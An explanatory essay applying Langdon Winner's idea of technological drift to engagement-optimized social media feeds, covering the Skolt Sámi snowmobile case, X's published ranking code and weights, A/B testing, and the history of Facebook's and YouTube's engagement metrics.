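# Engagement-optimized social media feeds as a case of technological drift

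## What is technological drift?

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that a person sees on opening a service such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or TikTok. These services hold far more material than anyone could look through, so software called a ranking system, or recommender system, chooses what each user sees and in what order. People set the system's goal, adjust it and sometimes overrule it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *algorithmic displacement of social trust* describes selection and distribution on the platforms as a patchwork of automated systems and human decisions.

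The goal is usually engagement, which means user behaviour that the company can record, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and minutes watched. The system predicts how a given user will respond to each candidate post, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. A user may want to keep up with friends or learn something, and a society may want well-informed citizens, but server logs record clicks rather than either of these outcomes.

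Technological drift occurs when technologies developed for narrow purposes add up to results that nobody chose and few can control. The political theorist Langdon Winner used the term in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Critics say engagement-optimized feeds scatter people's attention, embitter politics and make adolescents unhappy, though researchers still dispute much of the evidence. If some of these charges are true, the concept seems to fit, because people built the feeds on purpose but aren't usually accused of intending these effects. What the companies knew is a separate dispute.

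### Winner's account

Winner sought a position between voluntarism, the view that people choose their technologies and answer for how they use them, and determinism, the view that technology develops by its own laws and society follows. He drew on the economist Robert Heilbroner's observation that determinism is the problem of a particular period, in which the forces of technical change have been unleashed but the agencies that might guide them are still rudimentary. Winner suggested that "drift" was perhaps a better label for that condition than determinism, since the change has no fixed destination.

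He presents the account as the common thread of much writing of his time. Many technologies come into use, and the people who design and apply each one have only a few considerations in view. The technologies then affect one another and the society around them in ways that no person or institution anticipates. Except in cases of extreme danger or disaster, there is almost no way to regulate their combined effects. People still formally use and control the technologies, as when a driver steers a car or a manager runs a plant, but control over each part does not give anyone control over the whole.

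This is a problem for politics because people cannot organize around an effect they do not yet know about. Theorists of American pluralism, from James Madison to Robert Dahl, pictured public life as a contest among interest groups, in which people notice that something affects them, organize, and fight other groups for a share of what there is. When a technology's effects arrive quickly and are hard to reverse, the group that would have opposed them forms only after the damage, and can then ask only for compensation or a different split of the benefits. Winner's examples are pollution and the loss of privacy caused by information technology. He calls the resulting style of politics "barndoor closure", after the saying about closing the barn door once the horses have left.

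The standard remedy in Winner's day was technology assessment, organized research into the likely effects of an innovation before it spreads. A 1969 National Academy of Sciences report observed that people presume new technologies are harmless partly because no institution has the job of making the strongest case against them. It urged government agencies to involve more of the public in assessment. Winner doubted that better data and more vigilance would be enough, because he thought part of the problem was confusion about what it means to choose or control a technology.

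### Unforeseen, or merely unlimited

An obvious objection is that this account applies to everything people do, since every action has consequences that the actor did not foresee. Winner discussed this point over several pages, quoting Solon of Athens on the danger in any undertaking and Hannah Arendt on deeds that set off endless chain reactions. If drift meant only unforeseen consequences, the concept would apply to wars as much as to technology and would add nothing to the understanding of technology in particular.

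Winner first refines the idea by separating effects that nobody could have foreseen from effects that somebody could have foreseen and limited. Philo Farnsworth, who developed an early television tube, had only the faintest sense of what it would mean for social life, and it would be unfair to expect more of him. But anyone could have predicted that city noise would keep rising, and authorities could have capped it before it endangered health. They did not, and the public ended up, in Winner's words, "both surprised and impotent". He counts both kinds of effect as drift, and he thinks many of the ills people call "unintended consequences" were, like city noise, foreseeable and could have been limited.

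The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has made a similar complaint about social media. *Democracy and Technology*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, describes her disagreement with the journalist Alexis Madrigal, who had assumed that Facebook's role surprised nearly everyone. Tufekci answered that she and many other academics had published on the subject but hardly anyone had listened. If she is right, ignorance does not fully explain what followed.

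The second refinement concerns the word "unintended". Winner calls unintended consequences "not not intended" because the original plan seldom included anything meant to prevent them, whereas the word suggests that a careful plan went wrong by accident. He thinks societies have mostly introduced technologies like a driver who crashes without ever having checked the brakes. That driver did not mean to crash but did nothing to avoid it, unlike one who checked the brakes and the forecast and then hit black ice.

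Winner goes further and treats the omission as a kind of policy. Everyone knows that technology always does more than its makers intend, and modern societies have come to rely on the unintended effects. They welcome the good ones as progress and tolerate the bad ones as a necessary part of it. He calls this a "voluntary determinism" that serves people well as long as they do not ask too early where it is taking them.

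This makes a diagnosis of drift less comforting to a manufacturer than it first sounds. *Unintended by Design*, an article that traces the phrase "unintended consequences" to the sociologist Robert Merton, argues that people use it to dismiss ethical and political concerns. On Winner's reading, the phrase excuses little, because failing to look for the consequences is also something people did.

Winner ends the discussion with television. He remarks that children had been watching it for almost thirty years when social scientists suddenly took up its effects on them as a legitimate question. The line is a quip, and he cites no survey of the research to back the figure, but it illustrates the order he has in mind, in which a whole population tries a technology before researchers study it.

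### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

Winner's most detailed case comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, a community of reindeer herders around Sevettijärvi in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought in the first snowmobile, which he used mainly for fishing trips. Helander-Renvall, in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, dates his purchase to late 1961. By 1963/64 the northern herding districts had 60 machines, and a couple of years later they had 335.

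The herders had a clear and narrow purpose, to herd faster, and snowmobiles served it. They could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. Tame reindeer went wild, and then only a party of snowmobiles could corral them. The herds shrank as fertility fell, possibly because the mechanized chases strained pregnant females. Many families sold animals to pay for snowmobiles and their upkeep, and eventually dropped out of herding. A highly egalitarian community became unequal very quickly.

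The Skolts chose the snowmobile, but Winner argues that they chose nothing beyond it. He distinguishes real choices from adaptive responses to conditions that a new order has already created. Helander-Renvall's summary of the research shows how choice gave way to adaptation. In the district that first took up the machines, wealthy and influential herders bought them first. As mechanized herding spread, taking part on skis became increasingly difficult, and the remaining herders came under heavy pressure to buy machines too. Families that bought late did so mostly to remain part of the herding system.

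Later research supports the outline of this story but adds a second cause. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, found that the whole Skolt population of Sevettijärvi drew a living from reindeer in 1951, but only 25 per cent of its 220 people took part in herding in 2002. Itkonen agrees that the cost of machines drove many herders out, but he also points to the concentration of reindeer ownership, which the Finnish state encouraged after Finland joined the European Union in 1995. Only owners of at least 80 reindeer received subsidies, and about 85 per cent of the local herders objected. The state intended this policy to produce fewer and larger herds, so the part of the decline that it caused was not drift.

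The same machine had different effects elsewhere. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra*, reports no comparable upheaval among the reindeer nomads of the Russian tundra. Distances there were long, fuel and spare parts were a problem, Soviet planners had other priorities for transport, and the herders' existing sleds were convenient. Stammler calls his evidence rather anecdotal, but he is probably right that crediting all the change in the Arctic to mechanized transport is "overstating the case".

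None of this weakens Winner's argument much, because he never claimed that the machine alone determined the outcome. But it does mean that anyone who claims a society drifted into some condition through a technology must first show that the technology contributed to it, preferably by comparing people or places with and without it.

### When the means reshape the ends

The book uses two further terms to describe what happens once a technology is established. The technological imperative is the need to rearrange the world to supply what a technology requires to work, as cars require roads, fuel and repair shops. Reverse adaptation occurs when people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have, instead of choosing means to suit their ends.

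Winner's discussion of school testing shows reverse adaptation acting on a proxy. Test scores began as a stand-in for learning but came to determine what schools treated as learning. Machine-scored tests were supposed to measure how well American students had learned, but they could register only what a student can express by marking squares in a four-hour examination. Students and teachers soon realized this, and it was not unusual for high-school seniors to spend most of their time practising what the College Board's tests rewarded. Concern grew that basic writing was deteriorating, and an official of the testing organization reported that teachers were saying schools would stop valuing writing if the tests left it out.

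The parallel for social media would be a newsroom that at first uses shares to learn what readers care about, but eventually treats shares as the goal. Reverse adaptation could also affect users, if they came to want whatever the feed is good at supplying.

### How to test a case for drift

Son's encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* collects the main objections to Winner's line of thought. Some critics hold that tools are neutral and that humans remain in full control of them. Social constructivists, who study how social groups shape technical designs, argue that the modern bicycle displaced the design with the large front wheel because people began to see the bicycle as transport rather than sport. This explanation requires no inner drive towards efficiency. Son replies that theories like Winner's concern the movement of the technological system as a whole, so the path of any single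 device is irrelevant. He adds that Winner considers technology only semiautonomous, since people let it get out of hand and could intervene.

That reply makes the idea harder to apply to feeds. A ranking system is a single product with an owner, its engineers can change what it optimizes, and a few dominant companies own most of the platforms. This looks more like control than drift. Anyone who describes feeds as drift therefore has to claim either that the important effects arise from the feed in combination with things the company does not run, such as phones, advertisers, publishers, political campaigns and the habits of a school class, or that the company can alter the system but cannot choose the outcome. Evidence could support or undermine either claim. Winner himself conceded that some technological changes are truly voluntary, and feeds might belong on the list of them that he invited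 readers to send him.

Four questions, drawn from his account, make the matter easier to settle.

1. Was the target narrow? Drift requires a system that its makers built to raise a few measured quantities, with little else in view. Evidence that they gave real weight to wider effects from the start would count against it.

2. Did important effects fall outside the target? The effects have to be real, and the ranking system has to have helped cause them. If careful comparisons of people with and without engagement ranking turn up no difference in attention, politics or wellbeing, then there is nothing for drift to explain, however bad things have become for other reasons.

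3. Did anyone choose the total result? Choosing a feature or a metric is not enough, just as buying a snowmobile was not a vote for inequality. A person or company that foresaw the overall result and wanted it would defeat the drift reading outright.

4. Did correction come late and meet resistance? On Winner's account the people affected organize only after the technology has taken hold, and by then others have come to depend on it. A prompt correction that undid the harm at modest cost would suggest that somebody had been in control all along.

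A yes to the first two questions establishes little, because many products, including aspirin, have a narrow target and side effects outside it. The case depends mostly on choice and correction, where the evidence will be harder to interpret. "Not not intended" can be read to cover an effect that a company foresaw and ignored, but then no discovery about what executives knew could ever count against drift. A reasonable limit is that a harm still counts as drift if decision-makers were ignorant of it and never tried to find out, but counts as a choice if they knew of it, had a workable remedy and rejected that remedy to protect the target. Resistance to correction is also ambiguous. A company may find a system hard to change because users, advertisers and publishers have adapted to it, as one would expect from Winner's account, or it may just prefer the system as it is.

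## How does a ranking system turn engagement into a feed?

The target in a ranking system's code is a list of user behaviours, each with a number attached. Outsiders rarely see such lists. The best-documented exception is X, formerly Twitter, which published part of its ranking code in 2023 and much more in 2026. Leaked documents also revealed some of the numbers that Facebook used in 2018. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called the 2023 code a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use, so X can illustrate how the others work in outline, but not which numbers they use.

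A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs hardly any of this ranking machinery. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* explains how users of Threads, the company's text-based service, can switch to one. X's default feed, "For You", takes more steps to produce.

### Gathering posts and predicting behaviour

According to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code, the software starts by collecting candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, while Phoenix, the machine-learning component, searches the whole network for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. To do this, a trained model converts the user's past activity into a list of numbers and each post into another list. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and keeps the posts with the highest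 totals. In a simplified example with two numbers per list, a user with the list (0.9, 0.1) would get a total of 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). Even the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers per list.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the August 2026 version of the code, reports a few thousand candidates per request, of which 35 reach the screen.

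In the central step, a neural network estimates how likely the user is to like each remaining candidate, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, mute its author, report it, and so on. Its main input is the record of the user's past actions. The network is a transformer, the design also used in chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by the AI company xAI. X's documentation from May lists 15 behaviours. The August code has about sixty predictions, some of them quantities, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at a post.

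The network scores each candidate post only against the user's history, so the score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Engineers can therefore store scores and reuse them. But ten near-identical posts can all score highly, so separate rules have to remove some of them afterwards.

### The value model

At this point each post has a set of predictions, and the software needs a single number to sort by. The value model supplies it:

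score = sum over all behaviours *i* of (weight of behaviour *i* × predicted probability of behaviour *i*)

The probabilities differ for each pair of user and post, but the weights are normally the same for everyone and reflect how much the company wants each behaviour. Only the weights' relative sizes affect the order of posts, since doubling every weight would double every score.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, lists the weights Facebook gave to different kinds of engagement: 1 point for a like, 5 for a reshare and, as of January 2018, 15 to 30 for a text comment, depending on length. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that from 2017 Facebook treated emoji reactions as five times as valuable as likes. That weight applied to "love" and "haha" as well as "angry", and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized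 the headline's framing.

This example uses weights like Facebook's (1 for a like, 5 for a reaction, 30 for a long comment) and invented probabilities for one user and two hypothetical posts. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph. The user has a 0.10 chance of liking it, no chance of leaving an emoji reaction and a 0.002 chance of writing a long comment. Post B is a quarrel about parking, and the chances of the same three actions are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01.

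| Weights (like, reaction, long comment) | Score of post A | Score of post B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 30 | 0.10 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.16 | 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.44 |
| 1, 0, 30 | 0.10 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.16 | 0.04 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.34 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 0.10 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.09 |

The user is two and a half times as likely to like A, yet B wins easily under the original weights. About two-thirds of B's score comes from long comments, even though this user would write one on only one such post in a hundred. Setting the reaction weight to zero lowers B's score but leaves it ahead of A. With reactions at zero, A overtakes B only if the comment weight falls below 7.5, so B would still have ranked first at 15, the bottom of Facebook's range for comments. An engineer who wanted to demote posts like B would first have to find out which term contributed most to their scores.

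The formula also doesn't account for why people comment. If the model predicts only whether someone will reply, a furious reply counts as much as a sympathetic one. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's system wrongly treats outrage as interest.

### Adjusting the order and learning from the response

Once X has scored the posts, it lowers the score of each further post by the same author. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5 per cent, the third 43.75 per cent and the fourth about 34 per cent, down to a floor of 25 per cent. Posts from accounts that the user does not follow keep 75 per cent of their score. X also rearranges the list to keep similar posts apart.

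These rules can change the value model's ranking. If X's author rule applied to the quarrel in the example, B would score 0.19 as its author's third post of the day and still rank above A, which scores 0.16. As the fourth, B would score 0.15 and rank below A. The software then selects 50 posts, more than it needs, because a last check will remove some for spam, violence or other material that X restricts. Finally, it inserts the advertisements and may reorder ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to something its buyer would accept.

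As the user scrolls, the company's servers record what happens. The software adds these records to the history it uses for its next predictions, and engineers also use them to retrain the model. This creates a feedback loop, because the system's evidence about what people respond to comes mostly from posts it selected for them. If it wrongly gives a kind of post a low score, few people see such posts, and little evidence of the mistake accumulates.

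X has a partial remedy. Its code can lift a post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, where it may get some responses.

A user's response to one post can also lead the ranking system to show them more posts like it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of the content that provoked them. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes his post, in which he also said that X had since adjusted the weights.

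### What X's published code shows

Twitter's first code release, on 31 March 2023, omitted the trained models and the data behind them. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, it also omitted most of the weights. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a set of them in an accompanying readme file. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a retweet had a weight of 1. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists 12 for a click through to a profile, 0.005 for watching half a video, and −369 for a report.

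The 2023 code also contained much that engineers had specified by hand. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) identified terms that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner.

In January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In its documentation for the May version, X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers define because they think it matters, such as how often a user has liked a given author's posts. X now gives the transformer the sequence of a user's actions, and the model learns in training which patterns predict the next action.

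The weights were missing again until 13 August 2026, when X published a version with a codebase 10 to 15 times larger. The Russian-language report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) has the fullest list of weights.

| Behaviour | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | not in the accounts above | 20 |
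| Report | −369 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done. A claim quickly spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 is 468 times 0.5, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct it. They said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the report term usually subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

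The same caution applies to the claim in *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* that the 2023 weights make controversial posts systematically outrank agreeable ones. Replies are rarer than likes, so part of their larger weight only offsets that rarity. The weights alone don't show which posts ranked higher, because the ranking also depends on the predicted probabilities. The drop in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 also doesn't establish that replies now matter less, because a different model makes the predictions.

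The releases show that learned models have replaced hand-set rules for predicting which posts a user will respond to. People still decide how much each kind of response counts, and these weights are stored as constants in a configuration file.

X appears to change the weights often. Mick, an X user who read successive releases with the help of AI, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for pressing "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps over the following months. Nobody seems to have checked his figures independently. If they are right, each of the first two steps increased the penalty by exactly 10 per cent, which suggests that someone adjusted it by hand. The many adjustments after the score are also hand-set rules, so the documentation's claim to have eliminated "most heuristics" is generous.

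Outsiders may nevertheless have become less able to detect a bias. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, argues in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the 2026 code is less transparent than it looks. In 2023 a reader could find the term for Musk's posts by searching the text. In a transformer, a comparable preference would be spread over the learned parameters, and it might come from the training data without anyone intending it. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, pointed out in an interview reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves. For experiments, however, X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also withheld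 the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them.

This division of labour bears on the claim that a company can alter its system but cannot choose the outcome. X's staff can change the weight on replies whenever they like, but which posts rise as a result depends on the system's predictions of how users will behave. Employees don't write those predictions or direct the users, so they have to try the change to find out what it does.

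### A/B testing as a slower optimizer

Teams usually try out a ranking change with an A/B test, which compares two product versions on randomly assigned users. For example, a team might suspect that giving comments more weight would bring people back more often. It applies the new weight to the feeds of a small share of users, keeps the old weight for a similar group, and compares the two groups after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, any difference beyond random noise comes from the change. If the company's chosen metrics have risen, the team ships the new version to everyone, and it becomes the baseline for the next test.

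Facebook followed a procedure of this kind for its 2018 weights. CNN Business obtained an internal note from December 2017 about how to use "rigorous research and science" to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment. A spokeswoman told the outlet that Facebook had tested various versions before launch, as it would for any ranking change. The company built the first version in just over a month, which left little time for long trials.

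A/B testing is therefore a second optimizer on top of the ranking system. The ranking system finds the posts that score highest under a fixed value model, many times a day for each user. Testing works over weeks and changes the value model itself, along with the candidate sources, the filters and the layout of the app. Each test tries a change, and the company keeps it if it raises a chosen metric, such as daily visits or time spent. That metric is the real target, and the weights in the value model are only a means of raising it.

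This process can produce a large change that nobody chose. If a company ships a hundred changes that each raise time spent by 0.2 per cent, and the gains compound, time spent ends up 22 per cent higher. Someone approved each change after comparing two slightly different versions, but the company may never have considered whether people should spend a fifth more time on the service. The teams also do not need to know why a change works. A test can show that giving comments more weight brings people back without showing whether they return to see their friends or to argue.

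Randomized testing is a very good way to learn what a change causes, and it doesn't inherently lead to any of this. A company can add other measures to its tests, such as survey answers or the rate of reports, and refuse to launch any change that worsens them. X's feed has a slot for a survey in twelfth place. How much such measures restrain the process depends on whether a poor result can block a launch that raises engagement.

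### What a short test misses

A test compares two groups of users, only while it runs and only on the metrics the company records. It cannot detect effects outside those limits, however large the sample.

Slow effects are the simplest case. Suppose a change immediately makes people spend 1 per cent more time on the service, but irritates them enough that an extra 0.1 per cent of users leave every week. (All the numbers in this part are invented.) After two weeks total time is still up by 0.8 per cent, and the team releases the change. The gain is gone by about the tenth week, and after a year total time is down by 4 per cent. By then the team has released dozens of other changes and has no group of users without the changes left to compare with.

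Novelty produces the opposite error when people try an unfamiliar feature for two weeks and then ignore it. A longer test would correct both errors, because the slow effect eventually changes the metric. But it would not reveal a slow effect that never changes the metric. If a feed gradually makes people sleep less but they scroll as much as before, a test that measures scrolling will not detect the harm.

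Effects on other people are harder to capture. The test records only what account holders do on the service, so it has no data on a parent without an account whose child is on the phone at dinner, or on voters who hear a rumour from a neighbour. Even among users, the comparison is inaccurate if the two groups affect each other. If the new ranking leads its users to write 10 per cent more comments, and their friends on the old ranking write 4 per cent more in reply, the measured difference is about 6 per cent, which understates the effect of the change. An effect that fell equally on both groups, such as a coarser tone across the whole network, would not show up at all.

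Tests also miss changes in what creators post, for a related reason. Suppose a new weight triples the views that each user on the new ranking gives to provocative posts. In a test on 1 per cent of users, a provocative post gains only 2 per cent more views overall, because the other 99 per cent still have the old ranking. No newspaper or influencer would notice so small a gain or change their material because of it. After the launch, such posts get three times the views, and everyone who earns a living from the feed has a strong reason to make more of them. The test measured how users respond to the new ranking with the existing supply of posts, not how they respond once that supply has changed too.

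A trial with a few snowmobiles in Sevettijärvi would have failed in the same way, because it would have recorded faster journeys but none of the later upheaval.

Companies can test for some of this. They can keep a group of users on an old version for a year, which catches slow effects, although those users still see posts by creators who have adapted to the new version. They can change the ranking for a whole country at once, so that its creators adapt too, but a few countries make a very small sample and differ in many other ways. X's code also includes a switch, set to zero in the August release, that withholds a fixed percentage of pairings between a post and a viewer. X could use it to measure how a particular post affects the people who see it, but would learn little about the effect of living with a ranked feed, because every viewer in the experiment would still have one.

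## How did engagement become the target?

The companies have changed what they measure several times since 2006, usually because the old measure had begun to reward something they didn't want. Most of the new measures also recorded behaviour, and people who depended on the feeds learned to produce the behaviour being measured.

### News Feed and the move to ranking

Facebook launched News Feed on 5 September 2006, after a small team had worked on it for about nine months, according to Fortune (2016). Until then, users had to visit their friends' profiles one by one to see what was new. Most websites at the time measured success by the number of pages people opened, and a single page of updates would reduce that number. Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook’s News Feed is 10* (2016) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder and chief executive, as saying that the team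 never discussed this reduction before launch. If he remembered correctly, the feed did not begin as a way to maximize a metric.

More than a million people joined a Facebook group to protest against News Feed. Facebook kept the feature anyway because its data showed that people were using the site more than before. Zuckerberg noted the irony that users were finding the protest groups through News Feed, so the protest presumably added to the activity that led the company to keep it.

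Facebook's first News Feed listed updates by time, but it became too long to read as people added friends and posted more. The World Economic Forum (2016) dates the first ordering algorithm to 2009. By 2013 the median user had 1,500 potential posts a day, and the software showed about 300 of them, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. It chose them largely by likes, clicks, comments and shares. In *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016), Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, wrote that the company expected people to spend more time on the feed and enjoy it more if they saw what they cared about first.

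These measures had faults that Facebook soon tried to fix. By 2015 it was also surveying users about viral posts, as its employees Tas and Chiraphadhanakul (2015) explained in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*. In 2016 it changed the ranking to demote clickbait, meaning headlines that withhold information to get people to click.

In May 2018, a Facebook employee raised a less obvious problem with ranking in an internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*). The employee argued that because ranking hides posts from people a user doesn't care about, there is no downside to adding them as friends. As a result, friend lists would grow, being friends on the site would mean less, and people would share fewer personal things. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the argument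 was conjecture, but personal posts on Facebook had been declining for years.

### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that attracted clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives an example from Cristos Goodrow of YouTube. A viewer looking for footage of a famous punch would click on a promising title, find a man in his living room talking about the punch, and try one video after another. The software counted each click as a success even though the viewer hadn't found the footage.

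On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it recommended. In a post that August, YouTube said it now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site, including on whatever they watched next. It expected this to identify videos people were happier with, and to bring creators more engaged audiences and more revenue.

YouTube later recalled that views immediately fell by 20 per cent, while time spent watching rose at once and kept rising. This shows only that the software was hitting its new target, though the company took it as confirmation. People can watch something for an hour and wish they hadn't. YouTube eventually conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", in a post whose author admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

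Creators started to adapt within months. Some made their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others made them longer to accumulate minutes. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't work because it was measuring the whole session. But by 2019, critics inside and outside the company were saying that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, as Fortune (2019) reported.

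YouTube's next fix was to survey viewers, who rate a video from one to five stars. It uses the answers to calculate what it calls "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable. Surveys capture stated preferences, which are what users say they want rather than what they click or watch. This was a departure from counting behaviour, but a limited one, because valued watchtime is still measured in minutes.

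### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined throughout 2017. Users' original posts had been declining for longer, despite the company's efforts to stop it. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from internal documents that staff feared people would eventually stop using the service. The staff never worked out exactly why the numbers fell, but concluded that video and other professional material was probably part of the problem.

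In *Hard Questions* (2017), a review of research on wellbeing, Facebook publicly said that it wanted to be a place for meaningful interactions with friends and family. On 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*). He cited research finding that passively consuming media was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall, but the remaining time to be more valuable.

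The two motives are compatible. An employee in an internal training video cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them.

The new measure, known inside the company as MSI, was the points system in which a long comment counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A long comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, while a friend's like was worth 1 if friends' interactions counted in full. This meant the formula could favour an argument among strangers, although it was meant to bring friends together.

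Facebook based the weights partly on surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries, which asked what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also based them on experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to predict how much more their writers would post. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare without added text counted five times as much as a like. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

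The change eased the decline that had worried staff. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. The evidence on time spent is inconsistent. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites an internal note of November 2019 which found that MSI had increased both revenue and time spent looking at News Feed. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, but neither gives figures that would settle it. On 31 January, less than three weeks after the announcement, Fortune (2018) reported a drop of roughly 5 per cent in time spent, so earlier changes probably caused much of it.

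Users were less pleased than the usage figures suggested. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse, although one memo reported that they considered posts from close connections more meaningful.

The company also did not apply the principle everywhere. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was balancing MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions. Facebook had introduced MSI as a better guide to what was good for people, but in these cases it judged the measure by whether people kept coming back.

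### How publishers and parties adapted

Facebook told publishers fairly clearly what would count in ranking. In an announcement quoted in Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed* (2018), Mosseri warned that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most distribution. *Facebook webinar re* (Berke, 2018) contains notes from a webinar three weeks later in which the company explained its scoring to publishers. Traffic to BuzzFeed, an online publisher specializing in viral material, fell 13 per cent in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. ABC News lost 12 per cent and Breitbart 46 per cent.

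That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best on the platform. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. He said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

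Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, but Facebook's own researchers found something similar. A November 2018 memo reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This doesn't prove that the January change was responsible, since a provocative story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. A 2017 report mentioned by Nieman Lab (2021) found that highly political publishers were already especially good at making readers angry. The new weights probably increased the reward for a technique that publishers already knew.

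Political parties described the same incentive. Facebook researchers who visited the European Union reported in April 2019 that parties in several countries believed the change had made politics worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried not to use them but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

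All of this is testimony from people who might prefer to blame an algorithm for their own conduct. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) includes an independent check on the main Polish parties by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that negative posts became more likely to receive many shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere. His data are therefore stronger evidence of a change in what was rewarded than of a change in the parties' behavior.

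Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 per cent rise over 15 months in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which started before the ranking changed and could explain much of the rise.

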